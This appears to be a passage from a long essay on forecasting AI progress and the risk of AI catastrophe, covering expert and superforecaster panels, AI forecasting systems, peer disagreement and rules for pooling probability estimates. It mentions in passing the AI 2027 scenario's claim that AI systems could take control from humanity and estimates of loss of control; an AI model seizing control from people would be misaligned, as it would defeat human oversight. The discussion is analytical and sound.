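A tournament records what people thought at one time. In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to survey the same people every month until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping the full range of views about what AI will do, and why people hold them. The panel has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

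Experts' views on AI differed little by profession in the early surveys, although people often assume that economists doubt AI and engineers believe in it. The institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between professions and found a significant difference in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would give about 5%. The disagreement was between individuals within each profession. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would, by 2040, substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of very hard problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less.

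The institute misreported one early result. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the "rapid" scenario was the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI could outdo any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute announced as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected its wording after readers including titotal pointed out the mistake. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability, since a pollster can predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote while being 90% sure that the candidate will win. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the 23% by a chance of catastrophe as if it were the probability of rapid progress.

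In spring 2026 the panel was asked again, as in its first survey, how important AI would be by 2040. Answers were on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade) and electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. Most individuals' answers changed by no more than one level.

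On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but the superforecasters' median year for this was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals on nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but they revised their forecasts after finding they were wrong.

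They may still not have moved far enough. The institute also asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and both groups expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so most of the increase they had expected by December had already happened.

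### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a year and a half of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He included his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of the panel.

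| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
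| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic about AI's scores than most of the panel, so the typical forecast missed by more than his did. He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast scores halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so at the same rate of progress, a score of 10% would next rise to 20%, not 12%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

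Both errors are easy to make when forecasting from the outside view. In most subjects, including those where the superforecasters built their reputations, it is good practice to expect an unusual burst of progress to fade.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's team, has been one of the most accurate forecasts so far. Todd cites the team's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 80%, an event set two years after the scenario's start would happen six months late. This is a good result, especially since the scenario described the single most likely course of events, and the team thought delays would probably push the real dates back. But its most important claim, that AI systems become able to take control from humanity, concerns events whose predicted dates have not yet arrived. Its record so far is mostly about the speed of progress, as was that of Kokotajlo's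 earlier scenario.

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders depends on which of their statements are counted. He says that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. But in December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which it did not. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, lists Musk among those who were too optimistic. Leaders make many loosely worded predictions and no one scores all of them, so their record is less reliable than that of people who answered fixed questions.

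### The surprise in mathematics

The worst forecasts were about mathematical research. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, was released on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

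The researchers could have had a median of 2054 and still thought 2026 was possible. Someone with that median might have given the next two years a 5% chance, and events with a 5% chance do happen. But other forecasters also gave low figures, and some did so shortly before it happened. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Someone who had said 50% would have given ten times as much probability to what happened.

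A few people did expect it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast by a prominent optimist is weak evidence of skill when it is picked out because it came true, but it shows that the result was imaginable beforehand.

The researchers' poor result fits an earlier one. AI researchers' 2016 forecasts looked good a few years later, but Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, found that researchers in the 2022 survey often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. A person can publish good research on one part of AI without following the rest, and a forecast that starts from an outdated picture of AI will predict progress too late, however carefully it extends the trend.

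Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and discoveries that need new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try an enormous number of approaches and learn which work. The gap may be larger elsewhere, because nobody can check a plan for running a company or winning a war in the same way.

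### Capability and consequences

Forecasters have not underestimated everything. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 of its readers and followers for forecasts to the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, helped to analyse the results. These are some of the medians:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
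| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

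The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. So it was possible to predict AI's test scores a year ahead, but the people who did it were far from typical. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of causing an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. They were right about FrontierMath in the same year that Todd counted as an optimist on the expert panel with a lower forecast for a later date.

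This may be weaker evidence in favour of people who worry about AI than it looks, because within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, and if anything slightly worse. One explanation is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores will lead to. For example, a sceptic can predict every score correctly and still think the tests measure the wrong things.

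The same 421 people made larger errors on questions about AI's effects on the world than on questions about tests, and they erred in both directions. They expected half the revenue that the companies earned and three times the actual level of public concern. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and related risks from medium to high, partly because they doubted that AI could give real help to people with little training. OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI points out that forecasters had less good data on effects like these, so they had fewer trends to extend.

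Forecasts about the wider economy have held up so far. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. AI revenue can multiply several times in two years and still be small compared with a whole country's output. The forecasters deserve only modest credit, since anyone who assumed nothing would change would have predicted the same. But the result counts against people who thought such capable systems would transform the economy immediately.

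Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, and have done so for several years. Their errors about AI's effects on the world have gone in different directions, and there has been little to score for the largest effects. We can correct for an error that always goes the same way by moving the forecast dates earlier or raising the probabilities, but if the direction keeps changing, we should just be less certain.

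Conditional questions help separate doubts about AI's capability from doubts about its economic effects. In summer 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to suppose that AI progress by 2030 would be rapid, and then to forecast economic growth. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10% or more. These forecasts are far below the 30% a year that believers in explosive growth envisage. Experts' usual underestimation of AI can't explain the gap, because the institute told them to assume great capability. They doubt that this capability would produce such fast growth, and no past result shows whether they are right.

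### When the forecasters are machines

In 2026 AI systems became about as good as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as elections and share prices. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares the two. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems, including those of Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July.

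A separate contest had a similar result. Metaculus matches ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, and a score of zero means a tie. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The professionals were still ahead, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, notes that a lead this small could easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, so the best individuals may still have an advantage. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with the best humans, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't. He works with a company that makes such systems, but his earlier doubts make his change of mind more convincing.

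The superforecasters' side of the ForecastBench comparison is weak. They last gave forecasts in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, complains in *Not So Fast* that the comparison leaves out the discussion and updating that make its teams accurate. Another problem is that forecasters can see the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* found that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the price they saw and none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, a system could look as skilled as a superforecaster mainly by staying close to the market price.

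Even if AI systems could forecast as well as the best humans, they wouldn't help much in forecasting AI itself. Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields have failed there every year, whether people or machines used them. Some of the experts he consulted don't think there is an anomaly. If he is right, AI systems may share human forecasters' blind spot because they learn from what people have written, and the best of them copy good forecasters' habits, such as starting from base rates and expecting trends to slow.

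An AI system's low estimate of catastrophe is therefore not independent of human estimates. The systems behind the Automatic AI Risks Outlook have probably read those estimates. Forecasting elections well also doesn't show that they can judge AI risk. Alexander adds that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Most useful questions about AI risk are conditional, such as how much the danger would fall if governments slowed development.

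### What this implies for extinction estimates

The superforecasters' accuracy on other topics did not carry over to AI in the years that could be checked, and within the tournament the more accurate participants were no less worried than the others. Both findings weaken the simple argument for the superforecasters' 0.38%, which was that the most accurate forecasters were the least worried.

But a mistake about capability is not enough to explain the whole gap between the superforecasters' estimate and the AI experts'. Suppose that extinction by AI requires AGI, and that a superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, as the panel's superforecasters do now. If they became certain that AGI would arrive, they would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction only from 0.38% to just under 0.5%. Their estimate would reach the AI experts' 3% only if they had initially given AGI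 less than a 13% chance. Some may have done so in 2022, but the sceptics in the 2023 study were about 90% sure that AI would surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by the end of the century, and still put the chance of catastrophe near 0.1%.

The speed of AI progress could matter more than the arrival of advanced AI, because faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe. In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress by 2030, where rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

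These figures allow a rough correction. Someone who accepts both, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats every other future as slow should put the risk at 4%. If the events of 2026 have raised their credence in rapid progress to 75%, the risk becomes 8%. The surprises of the past two years can therefore justify doubling the estimate, but on these figures no surprise about speed could take it above 10%. Anyone who wants to go above 10% or below 2% has to argue that the experts misjudge what happens once AI is that capable.

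The AI experts' 3% from 2022 needs correcting too, since they also gave a low probability to most of the progress that followed. Their lead over the superforecasters is a reason to trust them more about what AI will be able to do in 2030. It is a much weaker reason to trust them more about whether people could keep control of such systems, because none of the four results behind their lead tested this.

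## Combining the opinions of people who disagree

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group's record justifies ignoring the other, so a reader has to combine the two estimates somehow. The forecasters have the same problem, because each knows that many capable people disagree.

### When equals disagree

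Philosophers usually start with *epistemic peers*, two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. They have done this for years, and when they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks both should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

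According to the *equal weight view*, learning that a peer disagrees should move you about halfway to their opinion, so peers with credences of 50% and 10% should both end at 30%. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends this view with an example in which two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. Suppose one of them stays 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she will conclude that she was right in about 70 of them and is the better judge, even though she has observed only that they disagreed.

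Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts giving equal weight to two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, since the readings are all the evidence there is. But people who disagree about a body of evidence have that evidence as well as each other's opinions. Suppose it supports a credence of 20%, which one person correctly reaches, while the other reaches 80%. The average of their opinions is 50%, but the original evidence still supports 20%, so on Kelly's *total evidence view* both should end up below 50%. Kelly also objects that, under equal weight, people could make their unreasonable beliefs reasonable just by averaging them. If two people misread the same evidence and arrive at 70% and 90%, equal weight would make 80% the rational credence for both.

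Kelly is probably right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to apply because the person at 80% also thinks the evidence supports their estimate. Elga points out that even someone who has judged the races much better can't tell this by comparing answers. A person can go back to the evidence and look for a mistake. If they find one that the other person accepts, they needn't settle on the midpoint between their estimates.

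In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) points out another problem with the equal weight view. The view implies that its supporters should lose confidence in it when they meet philosophers who reject it, as many do. *More hope for conciliationism* reports that views of this kind have received largely negative attention since their early defences. Forecasters can still use the halfway rule as a habit that improves accuracy, even if it fails as a complete theory of rational belief.

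### What "equal" requires

Elga counts someone as your peer on a question if, before working out the answer, you would have thought the two of you equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. You have to make this judgement without using the disputed reasoning, or you could dismiss anyone just for disagreeing. But you can take the circumstances of the disagreement into account. Suppose you and a friend are splitting the bill for a modest dinner, and you calculate $28 each while your friend calculates $280. You needn't move halfway towards your friend's answer, because you would have said beforehand that absurd answers usually come from mistakes.

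Peers are harder to identify when the dispute is over method. Christensen describes two doctors with the same patient and two possible diagnoses, one simpler and one that fits the data slightly better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and gives the simpler diagnosis 65%, while the second cares more about fit and gives it 35%. If the simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, Christensen thinks the first doctor can't prescribe it while admitting that the colleague's opinion is equally well supported. The first doctor must either find fault with the colleague's method or move towards the colleague's view.

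Kelly argues that if the evidence allows a range of reasonable credences, someone at 70% has no reason to change on meeting someone slightly lower. The range for AI catastrophe is very wide, because reasonable people start from very different priors. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners can't knowingly go on disagreeing, but his proof assumes that they share a prior.

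The dispute about AI is much more like the doctors' than the diners'. Many sceptics start from how rarely predicted disasters happen, while many worried researchers start from a mechanism, such as training that produces unintended aims. Two diners can compare years of bills, but we have no record of past extinctions to tell us which method works better. We therefore have little evidence about who is the better judge apart from the disputed reasoning itself.

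Elga thinks people whose dispute involves many connected questions often don't have to treat each other as peers. Opponents on abortion, for example, usually also disagree about many related moral and religious questions, so each already has reasons to think the other less reliable on the subject. Similarly, a sceptic may think that worried researchers are wrong about how quickly AI could gain physical power and how governments would respond. This reasoning lets people keep some convictions, but it can also protect a whole set of mistakes on either side. The best safeguard is to check the connected questions that have answers. The superforecasters predicted the speed of AI progress less accurately than the AI experts did, so they have less reason to discount the experts on that part of the argument.

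### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis defends a very strong form of deference in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks you should give your own impression that a claim is true no more weight than the same impression from someone equally reliable.

In his main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his peer, is 40% sure. Oliver hasn't seen the tree but knows both opinions, so he says 60%. If they have thousands of similar disputes and 60% of the trees turn out to be oaks, Oliver's average Brier penalty will be 0.24, while Adam's and Beatrice's will each be 0.28. If Adam tried to improve on Oliver's 60% by adding what he knows about the leaves, he would be counting them twice, because his 80% already includes them.

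Larger groups do even better if their members' errors are independent. The average of 100 equally good guesses typically has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. For most subjects, Lewis recommends finding the people most likely to be experts and believing them if they agree. If they disagree, we should have little confidence in any answer.

Lewis argues that when people dismiss experts as biased or incompetent, as they often do, they need to show that their own judgment is better. Economists may predict badly, but an amateur may predict no better, and political bias affects amateurs too. Someone with an argument that the experts have missed can publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. Lewis thinks that even people admired for being right against the consensus are wrong more often than not when they oppose it, though they do better than chance.

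His argument applies both to confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe and to confidence that it won't. Someone who puts the chance at 90% after reading two books should notice that people who know those books well have settled on 1%. The same goes for someone who finds the idea silly and says 0.001%, when many AI researchers say 5% or 10%.

### The case against modesty

Yudkowsky's main reply is that a consensus is only as reliable as the process that produced it. In *Inadequacy and modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he says he defers almost completely to the short-term prices of large companies' shares. Thousands of skilled people look for errors in those prices, and anyone who finds one can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price.

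But nobody could make money by correcting the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky had concluded from economics blogs that it was creating too little money. Its governors were specialists, but they earned no bonus when the economy grew, and outsiders couldn't overrule them. Under new leadership in 2013, the bank began to create far more money, and the economy grew by 2.3% after a period of decline. Yudkowsky calls this example cherry-picked. Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, so he was choosing between experts more than defying them. He also admits that he was badly wrong to endorse an unorthodox theory of obesity, and that he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected.

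Yudkowsky also objects that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. A modest person might reason that most people think their judgement is above average, many of them are wrong, and so their own confidence means little. By the same logic, if people are dreaming a third of the time when they believe they are awake, you should be only 67% sure that you are awake now. But your present experience is far better evidence than that overall rate. Similarly, a person who has tracked how accurate their forecasts were should use that record instead of assuming that they are average.

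He also doubts that modest people follow their own rule. Most people believe in God, but modest atheists rarely treat this as a reason to believe. Lewis does try to follow the rule, and puts the probability of God's existence at 10%, partly because some very thoughtful people believe in God.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend always trusting yourself. After losing a long argument with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach reasoning, he became reluctant to disagree with her. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's last chapter, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use them to fix a real fault tend to overcorrect.

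A large part of Yudkowsky's disagreement with Lewis is factual. Lewis says that rejecting modesty works only if experts fail fairly often and the people rejecting it can reliably tell when experts have failed. He judged that Yudkowsky's community had "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". The win was taking advanced AI seriously early on.

### Whose consensus?

A modest person who wants to defer to others about AI has to choose whom. The median estimate is about 5% among surveyed AI researchers and 0.38% among the tournament's superforecasters, while several company employees have publicly said 10% or more. Lewis accepts that when it is unclear who the experts are, choosing between them starts to require the personal judgement that modesty was supposed to replace.

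He suggests checking whether the groups have talked and whether one has moved towards the other. The tournament's discussions barely changed either group's views on extinction, but the superforecasters have since moved towards the AI experts on the pace of progress. This check therefore favours the experts only on pace.

Another option is to take a weighted average of the groups' estimates. Suppose the tournament's AI experts, who estimated 3%, get half the weight, the superforecasters get 30% of it, and company staff, who estimated 10%, get 20%. The average is then 3.6%. If the superforecasters instead get 70% of the weight, the AI experts 20% and the staff 10%, the average is 1.9%. The weights are guesses, and the staff estimate comes from a few people who chose to speak out, some of whom were forecasting only a single decade. But the two averages are much closer together than the estimates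 that went into them.

Yudkowsky's test gives no group special authority on the risk of extinction. An investor who correctly predicted human extinction would have no time to use the profit, and nobody loses money today for saying 0.38% when the true risk is 5%. Estimates of this risk therefore deserve much less deference than share prices. But people reasoning on their own get no better feedback than experts, so this isn't a reason to trust your own estimate more.

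Taking a weighted average of different estimates limits extreme confidence, just as allowing for a mistake in an argument does. For example, anyone who sees a one-in-ten chance that 10% is the right estimate of a risk should put that risk at 1% or more.

### Two ways to average

The simplest pooling rule is the *arithmetic mean*, which adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The main alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and, for *n* people, takes the *n*th root:

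pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The odds for 3% are about 1 to 32, and for 0.38% about 1 to 262. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 92, a probability of 1.1%.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% (AI experts and superforecasters, 2022) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 20% and 0.12% (concerned and sceptical groups, 2023) | 10% | 1.7% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
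| 10% and 0.01% | 5.005% | 0.33% |

For the 2023 groups, the choice of rule for combining estimates changes the result by a factor of six, because the geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. In the last two rows, reducing the lower estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changes the arithmetic mean but reduces the geometric mean by two-thirds.

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the answer is 5.5%, but the geometric rule gives 3.2%.

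Arithmetic pooling also stays consistent when people divide a risk into parts. Suppose the 10% expert assigns 9.9% to loss of control and 0.1% to misuse, and the 1% expert assigns 0.1% and 0.9%. The arithmetic means of the parts are 5% and 0.5%, which again add up to 5.5%. The geometric rule gives 1.04% and 0.3%, which add up to about 1.3%, but it gave 3.2% for the total.

The geometric rule works better when people learn something new, because it gives the same estimate whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose everyone in the 2023 groups accepts evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The geometric estimate rises from 1.7% to 15% in either order. The arithmetic rule gives 36% if they update first and 53% if they pool first. If exactly one group was right to begin with, 53% is correct, because the evidence also makes the concerned group more likely to be that group. Its weight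 should rise from 50% to 73%, and the 36% comes from keeping the weights equal.

One weakness of the geometric rule is that a single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled answer zero, whatever the other answers are. Some participants in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of zero for extinction by AI. Even among superforecasters whose answers were above zero, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest.

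On ordinary questions, the geometric rule has been more accurate than the arithmetic rule. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested it on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters, and it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On 847 questions from Metaculus, the average Brier penalty was 0.130 for the geometric rule and 0.138 for the arithmetic. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule, reducing the penalties to 0.116 and 0.122 respectively. Forecasters on such questions often know different facts about the same situation, which suits the geometric rule.

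The gap between 20% and 0.12% looks more like a conflict between two views of how the world works, so the arithmetic mean seems more suitable there. But the unweighted mean of 10% assumes that both views are equally likely to be right. Someone who thinks the sceptics are four times as likely to be right should say 4.1%. Combining whole groups also requires choosing weights. The 1.7% for the 2022 tournament comes from giving 32 AI experts the same total weight as 89 superforecasters, and giving each person the same weight would lower it to 1.1%.

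### When to go beyond the average

Sometimes the combined answer should be more extreme than any individual's. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which moves both to 80%. The combined answer should be 80% if they found the same evidence, but 94% if their evidence was independent, because the ratios then multiply to 16. Both pooling rules give 80% in either case.

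Forecasters deal with this by *extremising*, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example, a power of 2 is right for independent evidence and a power of 1 for shared evidence. Extremising gave the best results in Satopää's study, but on the Metaculus questions a power of 2.5 made the geometric rule's logarithmic score worse.

Extremising forecasts of human extinction from AI would be a mistake. The usual formula raises the odds to a power, which pushes them away from 50%, as though everyone had started there. With a power of 1.73, which one theoretical model recommends, the tournament's 1.1% would become 0.04%, about a tenth of what even the superforecasters estimated. If everyone had instead started from 0.1% and found reasons to worry, the same power would push the answer up to 5.8%. We don't know where people started. The participants also read many of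 the same arguments, so they had little independent evidence to combine.

Shared sources distort ordinary averages too. Suppose one person works out an estimate of 20%, another works out 0.38%, and eight more copy the second. The ten estimates have an arithmetic mean of 2.3% and a geometric mean of 0.6%, compared with 10% and 3% for the two original estimates alone. No pooling formula can identify the copies from the numbers alone.

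### Your own view and your view after deference

Even conscientious people can end up copying one another's opinions by taking them into account. Suppose five researchers each use their own reasoning to assess the chance of AI catastrophe. Ann gets 20%, while Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve each get 1%. The average is 4.8%.

Now suppose they publish their estimates in turn, and each person first averages their own view with all the estimates already published. Ann publishes 20%. Ben averages that with his own 1% and publishes 10.5%. Carla averages 20%, 10.5% and her own 1%, and also gets 10.5%, as do Dev and Eve. A journalist who collects the five figures will report an average of 12.4% and remarkable agreement among four of the researchers. That average gives Ann's opinion 60% of the weight, and the other four all privately reached 1%.

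If Ann had published last, the others would all have said 1% and she would have said 4.8%, for an average of 1.8%. The order of publication alone changes the result about sevenfold. Each researcher deferred sensibly, but treated published estimates as if they were independent opinions.

Lewis sees this danger in his own advice and recommends keeping the credence you reach by your own reasoning separate from the one you hold after allowing for what other people think. Some people call the first an *impression* and the second a *belief*. According to a commenter on Lewis's essay, Nate Soares often makes much the same distinction, although Soares is far less modest about AI than Lewis would advise. Impressions are more useful to other people, who can pool them without double counting, but beliefs are the better guide to action.

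Many people who publish estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe don't say whether they have already adjusted for other people's opinions. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10% to 20% was a reasonable figure once he allowed for what others thought. Someone who averages his 10% to 20% with those same people's estimates counts their opinions twice.

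Keeping an impression also lets people explore unpopular ideas without being overconfident in them. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops theories independently of the consensus but says that if he were made dictator, he should implement the consensus policy. If everyone just deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. Another commenter on Lewis's essay simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. Individuals did best when that average made up about 78% of their guess, but the more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the cow's true weight.

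People can fix this by reporting both numbers and saying whose opinions went into the second. Ben could write, "My own reasoning gives 1%, and after allowing for Ann's estimate I believe 10.5%." Carla would then average the 1%, not the 10.5%, with Ann's estimate and her own. If everyone did this, Eve could see all five impressions, and her belief would be 4.8% whatever order they published in.

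## Whether to state a probability at all

Reporting both an impression and a belief is worthwhile only if the numbers mean something. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probabilities given for AI catastrophe mean very little. They think people trust a claim about risk more when it includes a number, because many familiar probabilities, such as those insurers use, come from a sound method.

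A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past frequencies, a trusted model or their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think past frequencies can't justify a probability of extinction by AI because it has no suitable reference class. A good model can make up for missing frequencies, as astronomers' physical model of asteroid impacts does. The nearest equivalents for AI rest on the doubtful assumption that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and they don't cover whether people could control it.

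The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the top quarter of those experts gave figures at least 100 times higher than the bottom quarter of superforecasters.

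They object to governments relying on today's estimates of the probability of extinction. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones. They also allow that better evidence or theory could one day justify an extinction estimate, though they don't expect that soon.

The experiment on answer formats that Grace described supports them. According to titotal, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 2% in the usual format and 1 in 30 million in the other.

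### What a number adds

Scott Alexander defends stating probabilities without a formal model in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who conclude, without such a model, that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. Nobody would object to their saying so, but people are also unlikely to reach Pluto by then, and even less likely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, which would require overturning known physics. The team could invent a phrase for each degree of unlikelihood, but he argues that it is simpler to give a number, such as 5%.

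Describing a risk only in words can also hide a disagreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, use her remark to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind.

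Stating a number also makes forecasters accountable. In the winter of 2021 to 2022, Joe Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". On Metaculus, the crowd's probability of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded. Anyone can check how early those forecasters saw the danger, but it is hard to say whether "distinct possibility" was a good forecast. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, but people who also state numbers for AI's nearer effects build up a record.

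Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose contradictions that are hard to see in words. Suppose someone calls the risk of AI catastrophe negligible, doubts that an AI-assisted cyberattack will ever black out the United States, and admits that such an attack would worry them. If they put the risk at one in a million, the chance of an attack at 1%, and the risk after an attack at one in a thousand, their estimates break the averaging rule. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk requires an estimate of at least one in 100,000 today.

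Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it. He is answering the common complaint that a precise number implies more knowledge than anyone has. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that someone has biased towards an unknown side. A plain "no" doesn't convey the amount of evidence either. Alexander gives that answer when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested. He can describe the evidence separately if someone asks.

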